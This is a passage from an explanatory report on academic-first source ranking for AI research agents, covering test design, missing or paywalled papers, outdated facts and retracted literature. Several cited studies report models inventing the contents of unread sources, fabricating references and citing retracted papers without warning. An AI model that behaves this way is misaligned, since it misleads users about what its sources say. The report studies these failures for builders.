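1. Collect questions from the agent's real users. Before running anything, label each one by type, such as research findings, official decisions, recent events or software.
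2. Have experts write down the correct answers, using whatever source settles each question.
3. Prepare three versions of the agent: one with no rule, one with a general instruction to check its sources, and one with the academic-first rule. Keep the model, the tools and the search budget the same.
4. Run every question through all three versions on the same days, in random order. In a live service, where each user should get one answer, assign each question to a version at random.
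5. Remove the citations and have graders mark each answer correct, wrong or declined, without knowing which version wrote it.
6. Have other graders open the citations. They should score whether each source suits the question and, separately, whether it supports the claim.
7. Compare the versions overall and within each type of question, using a plan written before the results come in.

The second step avoids the weakness in the neurology study, where the answer key came from the permitted sites. If experts take every answer from a journal, an agent that prefers scholarly sources will have an unfair advantage.

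The test includes an agent with a general instruction to be careful because any such reminder may help. In *DRNoise*, a reminder that didn't rank sources more than doubled the number of correct answers. If the academic-first agent beats the plain agent but not the reminded one, the source ranking probably didn't cause the improvement.

Graders should not see the citations when they judge correctness, because a list of journal articles would reveal which version wrote the answer and might make the answer seem more convincing. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the sources may have influenced reviewers in the Icelandic study.

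Breaking the results down by question type can reveal harm that an average hides. Suppose half the questions concern research findings and half concern recent events. A rule might cut errors on the research questions from 12% to 6% but raise them on recent events from 8% to 14%. The overall error rate would stay at 10%, and the rule would look harmless. A builder who saw the breakdown could apply the rule only to research questions.

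Language models can do only some of the grading. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had people check 100 of a model's judgments about whether a source supported a statement. The correlation between the human and model judgments was 0.62, which the team calls moderate. People should grade at least a random sample from each version, so that the builder can see how often the automatic grader is wrong and whether it favours one version.

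### How many questions a test needs

Small tests are tempting because grading takes time, but they miss most realistic improvements. The usual formula for comparing two error rates gives the number of questions needed for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the error rate without the rule and p₂ is the rate with it. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% if the rule makes no difference. The value 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

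For a fall in errors from 12% to 8%, the sum in square brackets is 0.1056 + 0.0736, or 0.1792. Dividing by 0.04² gives 112, and multiplying by about 7.85 gives 880 questions per version. Other improvements from the same starting point need very different numbers:

| Error rate with the rule (12% without it) | Questions per version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3,839 |
| 8% | 880 |
| 6% | 354 |
| 4% | 177 |

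A trial with 20 questions per version could reliably detect only a huge change, such as a fall in the error rate from 50% to 12%. An agent with a 12% error rate has about an 8% chance of answering all 20 questions correctly, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that a priority rule has worked.

By the same formula, a test would need about 400 questions per version to detect the 8.6-point gap between web search and the Librarian, but the researchers had 91.

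Running the same questions through both versions can reduce the number. What matters then is how often one version is right and the other wrong:

n ≈ 7.85 × (share of questions where only one version is right) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose the rule corrects the answers to 7% of questions and introduces errors in another 3%. Errors still fall by 4 points, from 12% to 8%, but only 10% of the answers change between right and wrong. The test then needs about 490 questions, with both versions answering each one. If the rule changes many more answers in both directions, most of this reduction in sample size disappears.

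Running each question several times shows how much an agent's answers vary, but it doesn't replace testing more questions, because a model that misreads a question once will probably misread it again. Masanneck and colleagues collected 520 answers from each model in each setting, but from only 130 questions.

Unreliable grading further increases the number of questions needed. If graders mark 5% of correct answers as wrong and 5% of wrong answers as correct, true error rates of 12% and 8% will appear as 15.8% and 12.2%. With separate questions for each version, the test would then need about 1,455 questions per version instead of 880. Looking for the same improvement within each of four question types would take four times as many questions.

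A builder who cannot grade that many answers could use harder questions. If the agent starts out wrong 40% of the time, the test needs only 193 questions per version to detect a rule that cuts errors by a third. The result would apply to hard questions, though, and the rule might do less for the easier ones that make up most of an agent's work.

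## When the preferred source is missing or cannot be read

The tests in medicine and biology mostly used questions that a readable source could answer, but in ordinary use there is often no such source. How well an academic-first rule works therefore also depends on what the agent does when it can't find or read a preferred source.

An agent can end up without a paper in four ways:

| Case | What the log shows | What the agent may do |
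|---|---|---|
| No paper exists | Differently worded searches in several databases return nothing on the topic | Search endlessly, or stretch a paper about something else |
| The search missed the paper | The same at first, but a review or web page may later mention a paper that no search returned | Conclude that no paper exists |
| A paywall or block stops the agent | The paper is in the search results, but opening it returns an error, a login page or a test for robots | Cite the snippet, guess at the contents, or switch to a weaker page |
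| Only the abstract is readable | The page opens but contains only a few hundred words | Cite the abstract as if it were the whole paper |

If an agent's search missed a relevant paper, the agent needs to search better. If it found the paper but couldn't access it, it should look for another copy. If no such paper exists, it should look for a different kind of source. Someone who sees only the finished answer usually can't tell which of these happened.

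### Searching for a paper that isn't there

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) deliberately made a search tool return paragraphs belonging to other questions. Agents had eight actions to search and answer. They called the faulty tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most kept using it. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

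A stopping rule in the prompt worked only partly. Enforcing the same rule in software, by forcing the agent to answer after five useless results, raised every model's success rate on the failed tool. The team also offered a second search tool that worked. Two Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result, but Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17% of questions by the fourth action.

Most of these models were small, and Claude Sonnet 5 partly stopped on its own. Still, a builder who wants an agent to move on after two failed paper searches should have software count the failures and then remove the paper search tool.

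A tool can also report that it found nothing. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes an assistant for research groups whose search and reading tools label each result `resolved`, `not_found` or `thin_evidence`. The team took questions that the assistant had answered correctly, removed the source papers from its library and asked again. The assistant declined to answer eight or nine in ten, depending on the model. It had no web access in this test, so the result doesn't show whether it would have turned to a weak web page instead.

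### How often agents miss papers that exist

In 2025, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PaperAsk*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini to find arXiv papers on given topics. The chatbots missed more than 60% of the relevant papers, although every paper on arXiv is free to read. Those models are now old, but newer ones still miss many papers:

- Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, asked seven research agents to find the 19 papers behind a table in a review of heart-muscle proteins. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finding 53.7% on average, but its five runs ranged from 37% to 74%. GPT-5.5 found 38.9%.
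- Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, used a published review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms. The best of five tools found 42, and all five together found 57.

The tasks differ too much to show whether agents have improved since *PaperAsk*. The weather test was especially hard because 84 of the 102 articles mention the term only in passing. But each tool also missed at least 6 of the 18 articles that discuss it at length.

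Part of the problem is that databases search different parts of a paper. Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which also searches the full text, returned 183. An agent that used only Web of Science could easily conclude that hardly anyone had written about the subject.

Following references helps an agent find papers its searches missed. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that starts from a full paper and repeatedly follows the reference lists. It found about ten times the share of relevant papers that simple keyword searches found. Users rarely attach a paper to their question, but an agent can start from the most relevant review it finds.

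Weiss's warning about reading too much into a failed search matters most when a user asks whether an idea is new. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, ask what "new" can mean when the agents cannot access part of the literature. An agent can say only that it found no earlier version of the idea.

### Paywalls, blocks and pages that only seem to open

Al Kalbani and colleagues also measured the effect of access by running two coding agents with the same prompt, first without a library login and then with the University of Manchester's subscriptions. The total for OpenAI's Codex rose from 42 articles to 82, and for Anthropic's Claude Code from 15 to 79. Most of the gain came from journals on the publisher Wiley's platform.

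Agents also met barriers other than paywalls. American Meteorological Society journals are free to read after a year, but the society's website blocked Claude Code, which found none of its 11 articles before login. The site allowed Codex, which found 8. Wiley offers older articles in *Weather* only as scanned images, so a text search can't find a phrase in them.

A log can record a failed retrieval as a success. Websites answer each request with a status code, and 200 means success. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, tried to download 4,795 pages that experts had accepted as support for claims. The sites refused 25.7% of the requests and returned a 200 for 52.1%. According to automatic labels, 23.2% of the 200 responses lacked the page's main content, so the downloader got usable text from about 40% of the pages.

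An agent may be unable to read a paper even when it is open access. Challenge pages, which ask visitors to prove they are human, were common at several scholarly publishers. In one part of the sample, 35 of 36 pages from MDPI, whose journals are open access, were unusable.

Software can catch most of these false successes with simple checks that flag pages with very little text, requests that end up at the homepage, and pages that match what the site returns for a made-up address. In Zhang's reviewed sample, these checks together caught 86% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 5% of the good ones. Opening pages in a full browser recovers some of the missing text, but it took about 20 seconds per page, compared with less than 2 seconds for a plain download.

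Commercial search services can also prevent an agent from reading a source in full. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put test pages online and observed how AI services read them. OpenAI's service downloaded XML and Word files but rejected them, and xAI's read only the first half-megabyte of long pages without telling the user. After the researchers repaired a broken page, some services still reported it as broken, Anthropic's for up to 11 hours. An agent that gets an error should therefore look for the paper at a different address instead of retrying the same one.

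### Who lets agents in

Many sites use a file called robots.txt to list the automated visitors they don't want. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, about 6% of the top million websites disallowed the programs that OpenAI and Anthropic use to open pages for a user. Roughly 9% to 11% disallowed the main crawlers that collect training data. These figures cover all kinds of sites, so the rate among scholarly publishers may be very different.

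The effect also depends on the agent, so two agents with the same priority rule may be able to read different papers. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's service checked robots.txt before opening pages, while OpenAI's and xAI's did not honour it. Some news outlets block every popular AI crawler except the one from a company that has paid for a licence. *RefVerifier* (2026), which describes a tool for checking references, calls agreements with individual publishers the cleanest legal route to full papers but warns that they do not scale.

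Blocking AI crawlers could push agents towards worse pages. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of 3,369 reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of 710 misinformation sites, but it did not measure what agents read or cite. Blocking doesn't always favour weak sources. Seo and colleagues could open only 58.3% of 396,670 addresses that AI models had cited, and addresses on forums and question-and-answer sites failed most often.

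### Answering from a snippet or an abstract

An agent that can't open a paper can usually read its abstract instead. In a sample of 4,000 biomedical papers, *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) found that PubMed supplied an abstract for 99%. Crossref, a registry of publication records, supplied one for 75%, and for none of the 360 papers from Elsevier. An agent that relies on Crossref may therefore have only a title.

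Agents also rely on short extracts when they could read more. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested seven model setups on facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or the warnings on a drug label. Each model received ten search results, including a page with the correct answer, and could open pages.

| What the model did | Outdated answers | Unfaithful citations |
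|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but did not cite it | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 1.3% | 2.3% |

The researchers counted a citation as unfaithful only if the cited page contradicted the answer, a stricter test than whether the page supports it.

These differences don't show that skipping the page caused the errors, because the models chose when to read. Qwen3-8B opened no page in 76% of its searches, compared with 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3-8B also had the most unfaithful citations, so part of the gap may be due to it being a weaker model that happened to read less. The kind of question may matter too, since sports questions produced many of the worst results.

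A smaller experiment gives better evidence of cause. Walters and colleagues took 50 false claims about athletes' clubs and put the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt. Gemma-4-31B accepted 14 of the 50 claims when it had to find the page among search results, and none when the page was in the prompt. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49. But giving a model the page also removed the other search results, which may have misled it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of opening a page.

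Whether a snippet is enough depends on the question. Snippets contained the current fact for 45 of 50 finance questions but only 5 of 62 questions about drug labels. Snippets about athletes often included both the old club and the new one. The test did not include research papers, but a paper's dose for one subgroup is probably more like a drug-label warning than a company's revenue, so a snippet may omit it.

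When Wu and colleagues asked chatbots for the last sentence of a paper's introduction, the chatbots frequently returned text from the abstract. In a separate task, models had to judge whether papers supported sets of three claims. They failed 12% to 18% of the time when given web addresses and 1% to 3% of the time when given the full text.

### Guessing at what a source contains

Some models invent the contents of sources they cannot read. *What you see is all there is*, an essay from 2025, recounts how the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to choose among her published essays. ChatGPT praised essays it had not read, giving details that seemed plausible from their titles.

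References can go wrong in the same way. In *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five free chatbots the abstracts of 40 articles from leading medical journals and asked each chatbot for ten related references per abstract, with identifiers and links. Of the 2,000 references, 47.8% failed every check that applied. The rate ranged from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini.

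The chatbots did not necessarily invent almost half of the papers, because a real, relevant paper with the wrong identifiers could fail every check. A reference passed the relevance check only if it was the original article or appeared in that article's reference list. Gao and colleagues also asked the chatbots to confirm the identifiers and concluded that this did not seem to help, but they had no comparison group without the request.

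The study used free versions from 2025, so its error rates probably don't apply to the best current agents. In the newer test by Romanov and colleagues, five of seven agents invented no references. The other two invented some, and Qwen3.7-Plus made up 27 of its 60.

### Whether open papers skew the answer

Models cite open-access papers disproportionately often. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that 77% to 92% of the references it could confirm were open access, compared with roughly 50% to 55% of published research. In the test by Romanov and colleagues, the open-access share was 63% overall and 91% for Edison, an agent built for literature searches.

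The size of the gap depends on the field. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) cites estimates, some from 2018, that more than 80% of papers in astronomy and tropical medicine are open, but fewer than 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering. An agent that reads only open papers could do well on a question about malaria but miss most of the literature on drug manufacturing.

It is less clear whether this changes agents' conclusions, because these studies counted papers and did not compare answers based on open papers with answers based on all papers. *What you see is all there is* argues that open papers are worse on average because some publishers earn a fee for every article they accept. The essay gives no data for this, and there is reason to expect the opposite in some fields, since many large public funders require the research they pay for to be open.

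An article's age may be a bigger concern. The five tools in the Spanish plume test found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. An agent that misses more of the older articles could miss an old objection that nobody has answered.

A team with a library subscription can check how much missing papers affect the agent's answers in its own subject by running the same questions with and without the library login. If the answers rarely change, the missing papers matter less than the citation counts suggest.

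### When the rule pays

An academic-first rule helps when the agent can read a suitable paper and may hurt when it can't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent following the rule gets 5% of questions wrong when it has a readable paper and 20% wrong when it has to fall back. An agent that searches the open web from the start gets 10% wrong. If r is the share of questions with a readable paper, the error rate under the rule, in per cent, is:

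5r + 20(1 − r) = 20 − 15r

This is below 10 only when r is greater than two thirds. For any set of error rates in which the fallback is worse than open web search and a readable paper is better, the rule wins when:

r > (fallback error − open web error) ÷ (fallback error − error with a paper)

The calculation assumes that both agents face the same mix of questions, that they always answer, and that all mistakes are equally costly. It also assumes that the fallback does worse than ordinary web search. That is plausible if the agent has already used much of its search budget or settles for an abstract, but a builder can change it:

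| Error rate after fallback | Share of questions that need a readable paper |
|---|---|
| 30% | More than 80% |
| 20% | More than 67% |
| 15% | More than 50% |
| 12% | More than 29% |

If the fallback is as accurate as ordinary web search, the only downside of trying papers first is the extra time and money. Improving the fallback may therefore be easier than finding more papers the agent can read.

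The value of r can be higher or lower than the share of open papers in a field. One readable paper may be enough, so if three papers each answer a question and each has an independent 50% chance of being readable, the agent can read at least one 87.5% of the time. But many questions have no relevant paper, and the agent may miss or fail to open the ones that exist. Builders can estimate r from a sample of logs, as the share of questions for which the agent read the full text of a suitable paper.

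They should do this separately for each type of question. Suppose half the questions concern research findings, where r is 90%, and half concern recent events, where it is 10%. With the illustrative error rates, applying the rule to every question gives an error rate of 12.5%. Applying it only to research findings and using open web search for recent events gives 8.25%, assuming that open web search gets 10% wrong on both types.

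### A fallback procedure

Jaradeh and Auer, in *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper on what scholarly agents need, propose that agents stop with an error or warn the user when they can't reach a paper. Stopping makes sense for a systematic review, where a missing study can change the result. For most other questions, an agent can try the following steps:

1. **Label what happened.** Have software mark each paper as read in full, abstract only or blocked, and each failed search as "not found". A 200 status code is not enough to count a page as read.
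2. **Search once more in a different way.** If the agent has found no paper, it should try a second database and check the references of the closest review. After that, software should stop further paper searches.
3. **Look for a legal open copy.** Try PubMed Central, preprint servers, university repositories and the authors' own pages. If the user has a library subscription, use it where the licence allows automated access. Don't try to get around a block.
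4. **Look for an official or primary document.** A trial registry, a regulator's review or the original dataset may contain the same result.
5. **Use reputable secondary reporting.** Prefer a systematic review that describes the study, then an established news outlet. Cite the page the agent read, not the paper it describes.
6. **Disclose what the agent did not read.** Name the paper, give the reason, and mark any claim that rests on an abstract. If none of these sources answers the question, say so.

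*Distribird* (2026), a tool that collects values from papers for statistical models, automatically searches for a readable copy of each paper. The main link to an open paper often fails because the publisher blocks anything that isn't a browser, so the software tries other sources, from the cheapest to the most expensive, until one returns usable text. Official sites can block agents too. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) includes a notice from the US Federal Register that automated visitors are blocked from its web pages and should use its programming interface instead. An agent with access to that interface can still get the document.

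The open copy may be an earlier version of the paper, so the agent should say which version it read and check whether a later one has replaced it.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of AI-written code, is a good model for disclosing missing sources. It lists 687 reports whose full text the team could not get, broken down by year, publisher and access status. Of these, 305 were closed, but 244 were listed as open in Unpaywall, a database of legal open copies. This breakdown shows that paywalls explain only part of what is missing.

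An agent can disclose in one sentence that it could not read its preferred source. Suppose a user asks how many people over 75 stopped taking semaglutide in a particular trial. The journal article is behind a paywall, its abstract gives only the total for all ages, and the agent finds no open copy. A regulator's review of the same trial has the figure by age group. The agent should cite that review and add, "I could read only the abstract of the journal article, so I could not check whether it reports the same figure."

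## When the scholarly source is outdated or retracted

An agent can read a suitable paper in full, cite it accurately and still give a wrong answer. The facts may have changed since the researchers collected their data, or the journal may have retracted the paper. Academic-first retrieval makes outdated answers more likely, because papers take a long time to publish, and it doesn't prevent the agent from relying on retracted papers.

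### Why papers lag behind the facts

Phillips and Horn (2025), in *Review and Publication Times and Reporting Across Journals on Health Policy*, put the median time from submission to online publication at about 196 days. Times across the 48 journals ranged from 35 to 353 days, and the researchers had to estimate part of the interval for many journals.

Much of the delay comes before submission. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examines 1,845 publications that evaluate language models, a field where the lag is easy to measure because every model has a release date. The newest model in the median journal article was 504.5 days old at publication, compared with 218 days for preprints. In 545 articles with usable submission dates, the newest model was typically 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days, so faster peer review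 would remove less than half of the lag.

The most rigorous studies can also be the most dated. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. The slowness of trials was apparently not the main reason for this gap. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, compared with 16% of preprints. An agent that ranks trials above preprints on this subject will often choose evidence about older models.

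Review articles add more delay. *Assessment of publication time in Campbell Systematic Reviews* reports a median of 2.4 years from protocol to finished review, but also 21 months for systematic reviews, which make up over 90% of its sample. The data in the reviewed studies are older still.

An agent that can read only free copies may have to wait longer. According to *Ending the NIH embargo accelerated public access to funded research* (2026), papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health that reached PubMed Central through their authors did so a median of 374 days after publication in 2025 and 70 days in 2026. The 2026 figure leaves out papers that had not reached PubMed Central by mid-October, so it will probably rise.

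Citation counts also favour older work, so a search that takes the most cited matches, as one of OpenScholar's three searches does, adds to the lag. Models may also favour older papers themselves. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compares the papers that six models cite with those that human authors cite. For five of the models, the age gap was widest for citations to contrasting work, where the models' choices were on average 1.5 to 3.1 years older than the humans', though the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance. This bias is a problem because the paper an agent most needs is often a recent one that contradicts an established result.

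### Several versions of one document

A preprint, its revisions, the journal article and a later correction can all be online at once. The preprint's page doesn't always link to the final version. *PreprintToPaper dataset* (2025), which matches preprints on the biology server bioRxiv with journal articles, includes a "gray zone" category for preprints with a likely journal version but no official link to it. An agent should therefore search by title and author as well as follow any link.

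Official documents have the same problem. The French text of an EU directive originally required certain records to be kept for "at least one year", and a correction changed this to two. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 such passages and asked which one applied. The models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. When each passage carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, was right 65% of the time.

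The labels made the answer almost obvious, but software can give an agent the same labels. This is much safer than expecting the model to infer from the wording which version is current.

### The chance that a fact has changed

Suppose a fact changes at random moments but at a steady average rate. If T is the average time between changes and t is the age of the data, the chance of at least one change since the researchers collected the data is:

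P(changed) = 1 − exp(−t ÷ T)

If a paper's data are 18 months old and the fact it reports changes once every two years on average, the data's age divided by the average time between changes (t ÷ T) is 0.75, and the chance that the fact has changed is about 53%. For a fact that changes once every fifty years on average, t ÷ T is 0.03 and the chance is about 3%.

A paper's data can be much older than the paper itself. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, found three preprints posted on 15 July 2026 whose newest models were already 455 to 722 days old. A filter that admits only papers from the past month would have let all three through.

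The formula can also be turned around to show how stable a fact must be for the paper to be a good starting point. To keep the risk below p, T has to be greater than t ÷ −ln(1 − p). With data that are 18 months old, a risk below 50% requires a T of about two years, and a risk below 10% requires about 14 years. These two limits give a simple rule for ordering sources:

| Average time between changes | Chance that 18-month-old data are out of date | Order of sources |
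|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | Over 50% | Current official page or latest reports first, then papers for background |
| 2 to 14 years | 10% to 50% | Established source first, then a search for later changes |
| Over 14 years | Under 10% | Established source first, with a quick check that it still stands |

The 50% and 10% limits are a matter of judgement, and the boundaries move with the age of the data. If the data are three years old, the boundaries become about 4 and 28 years.

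Estimating T is the hard part. Counting past changes to the fact itself works better than measuring how often the relevant web pages change. If a medical society has revised a recommendation twice in ten years, T is roughly five years. Web pages change for many reasons, and *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) estimates that even pages found for "timeless" questions have a half-life of 22 days, although it tracked them for only a week.

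### Benchmark scores, guidelines and constants

AI benchmark scores belong in the top row. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say that model families are superseded every six to nine months. With T at 7.5 months, a comparison based on 18-month-old data has a 91% chance of leaving out a newer generation. The agent should start with the benchmark's own leaderboard and the developers' release documents, then use papers to learn what the test measures and where it is flawed.

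However, claims in the same paper can age at different speeds. Iacono contrasts a result tied to a date, such as a score that GPT-4o achieved in September 2024, with the general claim that "large language models" achieve that score. The first stays true, but the next model release can make the second false. Findings about how far students trust chatbots may last longer than the general claim. The agent should therefore estimate T for the claim it wants to make, not for the whole subject.

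Suppose T is five years for a clinical guideline. The chance of a change in 18 months is then 26%, which puts the guideline in the middle row. The agent should start on the issuing body's website, because a journal article about the guideline may describe an earlier edition. It should then look for trials and safety warnings published since the guideline's last literature search. The formula is only a rough fit here because many bodies revise their guidelines on a schedule, so a guideline that is overdue for revision is a greater risk than one revised last month, even if both have the same T.

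Physical constants usually belong in the bottom row. The speed of light has had an exact value by definition since 1983, so an old textbook will do. The gravitational constant is measured, and the international committee CODATA changed its recommended value from 6.67408 to 6.67430 (× 10⁻¹¹ in SI units) in its 2018 revision. Whether this counts as a change depends on the precision the user needs. It makes no difference to a school exercise but could matter to a physicist comparing precise measurements.

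### Agents often don't check unless asked

A good rule for ranking sources still fails if the agent never checks whether a fact has changed. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight models with web search for this failure, using people who had died or left office between February and June 2026. For each person, it asked a direct question about the change, such as whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare was alive. It also made an indirect request that did not name the person but to which they were an obvious answer, such as which veteran British computer scientists to invite to write a foreword.

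With the companies' own search tools and high reasoning effort, the models nearly always answered the direct questions about deaths correctly. On the indirect requests, the median drop in accuracy was 27.5 percentage points for deaths and 15 points for people who had left office. At low effort, the drops were 40.5 and 18.7 points.

The team also ran the models with a shared search tool to see what they searched for. In 13 of 15 setups, at least 75% of the failures involving deaths came from agents that never ran a search that could have revealed the death. More reasoning helped mainly by making the models search.

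The test exaggerates how often this happens in ordinary use, because the team kept only requests for which a model, with search turned off, had recommended the person all three times. But an agent that has just found a respected guideline is in a similar position. Nothing in the user's question suggests that the guideline might have been replaced, so the priority rule has to require the agent to check.

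Phukan and colleagues also point out a weakness in ordering sources only by speed of change. A death is a rare event for any one person, but it ruins every recommendation that depends on that person being alive. An agent should therefore also consider the cost of a mistake, and search when:

P(changed) × cost of an outdated answer > cost of a search

If an answer has a 3% risk of being outdated, one search to check it is worthwhile when giving an outdated answer would be more than about 34 times as bad as having to run the search, assuming the search would find any change. An answer about a maximum drug dose easily meets that condition.

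Builders who want to test this on their own agents need recent questions. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, without any search, answered 74.3% of questions correctly on FreshQA, an established test of changing facts, but only 20.5% of the paper's own questions, which come from recent news.

### Retracted papers keep their rank

When a journal retracts a paper, it usually leaves the paper online with a notice. The paper keeps its title, journal name and citations, so a rule that ranks sources by type still puts it at the top. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's reranking scheme would still give it the highest reliability score, 0.95. Later works that cite the paper may also lead an agent to it. Gracia found that 53% of 397 retracted papers were cited at least once in work published a year or more after the retraction.

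Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and five retracted shortly before the study. For each paper, they asked the tools to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, and say whether it was retracted and why.

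| Tool | Papers with all five answers correct | Papers included in an overview or list without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The bottom three tools are the ones built for research, so a scholarly tool cannot be assumed to filter out retracted work. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools search their own databases, which may not be updated regularly from PubMed, but they could not confirm this. Fifteen papers are too few for a precise ranking. The last column also overstates the performance of tools that failed to find the paper, because that counted as a correct answer.

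*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on a larger sample of 93 retracted stem-cell papers, asking which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in 46 of them. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers (the article gives 53 in one place) and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, mostly because it made up references instead. Naming the retracted papers was reasonable, since the questions were practically requests for them, but ChatGPT should have mentioned the retraction in the other 28 answers and Grok in the other 37.

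A smaller test used questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. ChatGPT referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

Language models can't reliably identify retracted papers from memory. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. The models said 82% to 88% of them had not been retracted. They wrongly flagged only 28 of 34,070 valid papers, so a flagged paper is worth checking, but the absence of a flag is little evidence that a paper hasn't been retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots were asked to find the retracted papers in a list of 132 publications.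 They were unreliable and gave different results when asked again.

Models don't seem to detect the underlying faults either. Horizons' *AI doesn't recognise when an article has been retracted* reports that ChatGPT 4o-mini failed to recognise serious mistakes in 217 retracted articles when asked to evaluate them. According to *Dead Science Walking* (2026), none of the model's 6,510 quality reports on these articles mentioned a retraction or a concern about reliability.

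Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and a current agent that looks up each paper online may do much better. A builder can make that lookup automatic.

### Checking a paper's status

Crossref maintains the Retraction Watch database and makes it freely available. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) explains that each entry is a retraction, an expression of concern, a correction or a reinstatement, with one or more of 111 reason codes. An agent's software can use it as follows:

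1. Find the paper's DOI, its permanent identifier. For a preprint, find the DOI of the journal version too.
2. Look up each DOI in Crossref and in a current copy of the Retraction Watch data. Do this when the agent writes its answer, because a result stored last year may be wrong today.
3. Attach the status and its date to the text before the model reads it.
4. If the journal has retracted the paper, don't let the agent use it as support. Read the reason and look for a replacement.

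Matching by DOI is safer than matching by title. When Gracia matched retracted papers by title and year, about 3% of the matches pointed to a different publication of the same work.

A retracted finding is not always wrong, so the reason for the retraction matters. Of the notices for 12,651 matches in Gracia's study, 27% mentioned mistakes or unreliable findings, 22% paper mills or rigged peer review, and 10% duplicate publication. A duplicate may report a sound result that already appeared elsewhere. The papers Labenbacher and colleagues used include a 2013 trial of Mediterranean diets, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted in 2018 and replaced with a reanalysed version. An agent that discarded the trial without looking further would miss the replacement.

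The check can't catch a flawed paper that nobody has retracted, and it may miss a very recent retraction. *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024) warns that databases mark retractions inconsistently. OpenAlex, a free index of research, did flag 392 of the 397 papers in Gracia's sample, but journals had retracted all 397 at least two years earlier.

A status check also doesn't show whether a paper builds on retracted work. A systematic review can pass even if its conclusion depends on a trial that was later retracted. When an answer relies heavily on one review, the agent should also check the review's main studies.

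*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for testing whether an agent handles retractions properly:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support claims)

An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted source without a warning, scores 0.95. That score looks excellent even if the retracted source supports the main conclusion, so a builder should also count the answers that cite any retracted source without a warning. Most ordinary answers will score close to 1, and the paper recommends concentrating on subjects that are contested or prone to fraud.

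### Why the newest page shouldn't simply win

Jaradeh and Auer recommend combining a preference for peer-reviewed sources with recency checks that mark old claims, because an agent that always preferred the newest page would avoid old papers but let back in the unreviewed claims that academic-first retrieval is meant to keep out. A press release, for example, can appear within hours because no outside expert has to check it.

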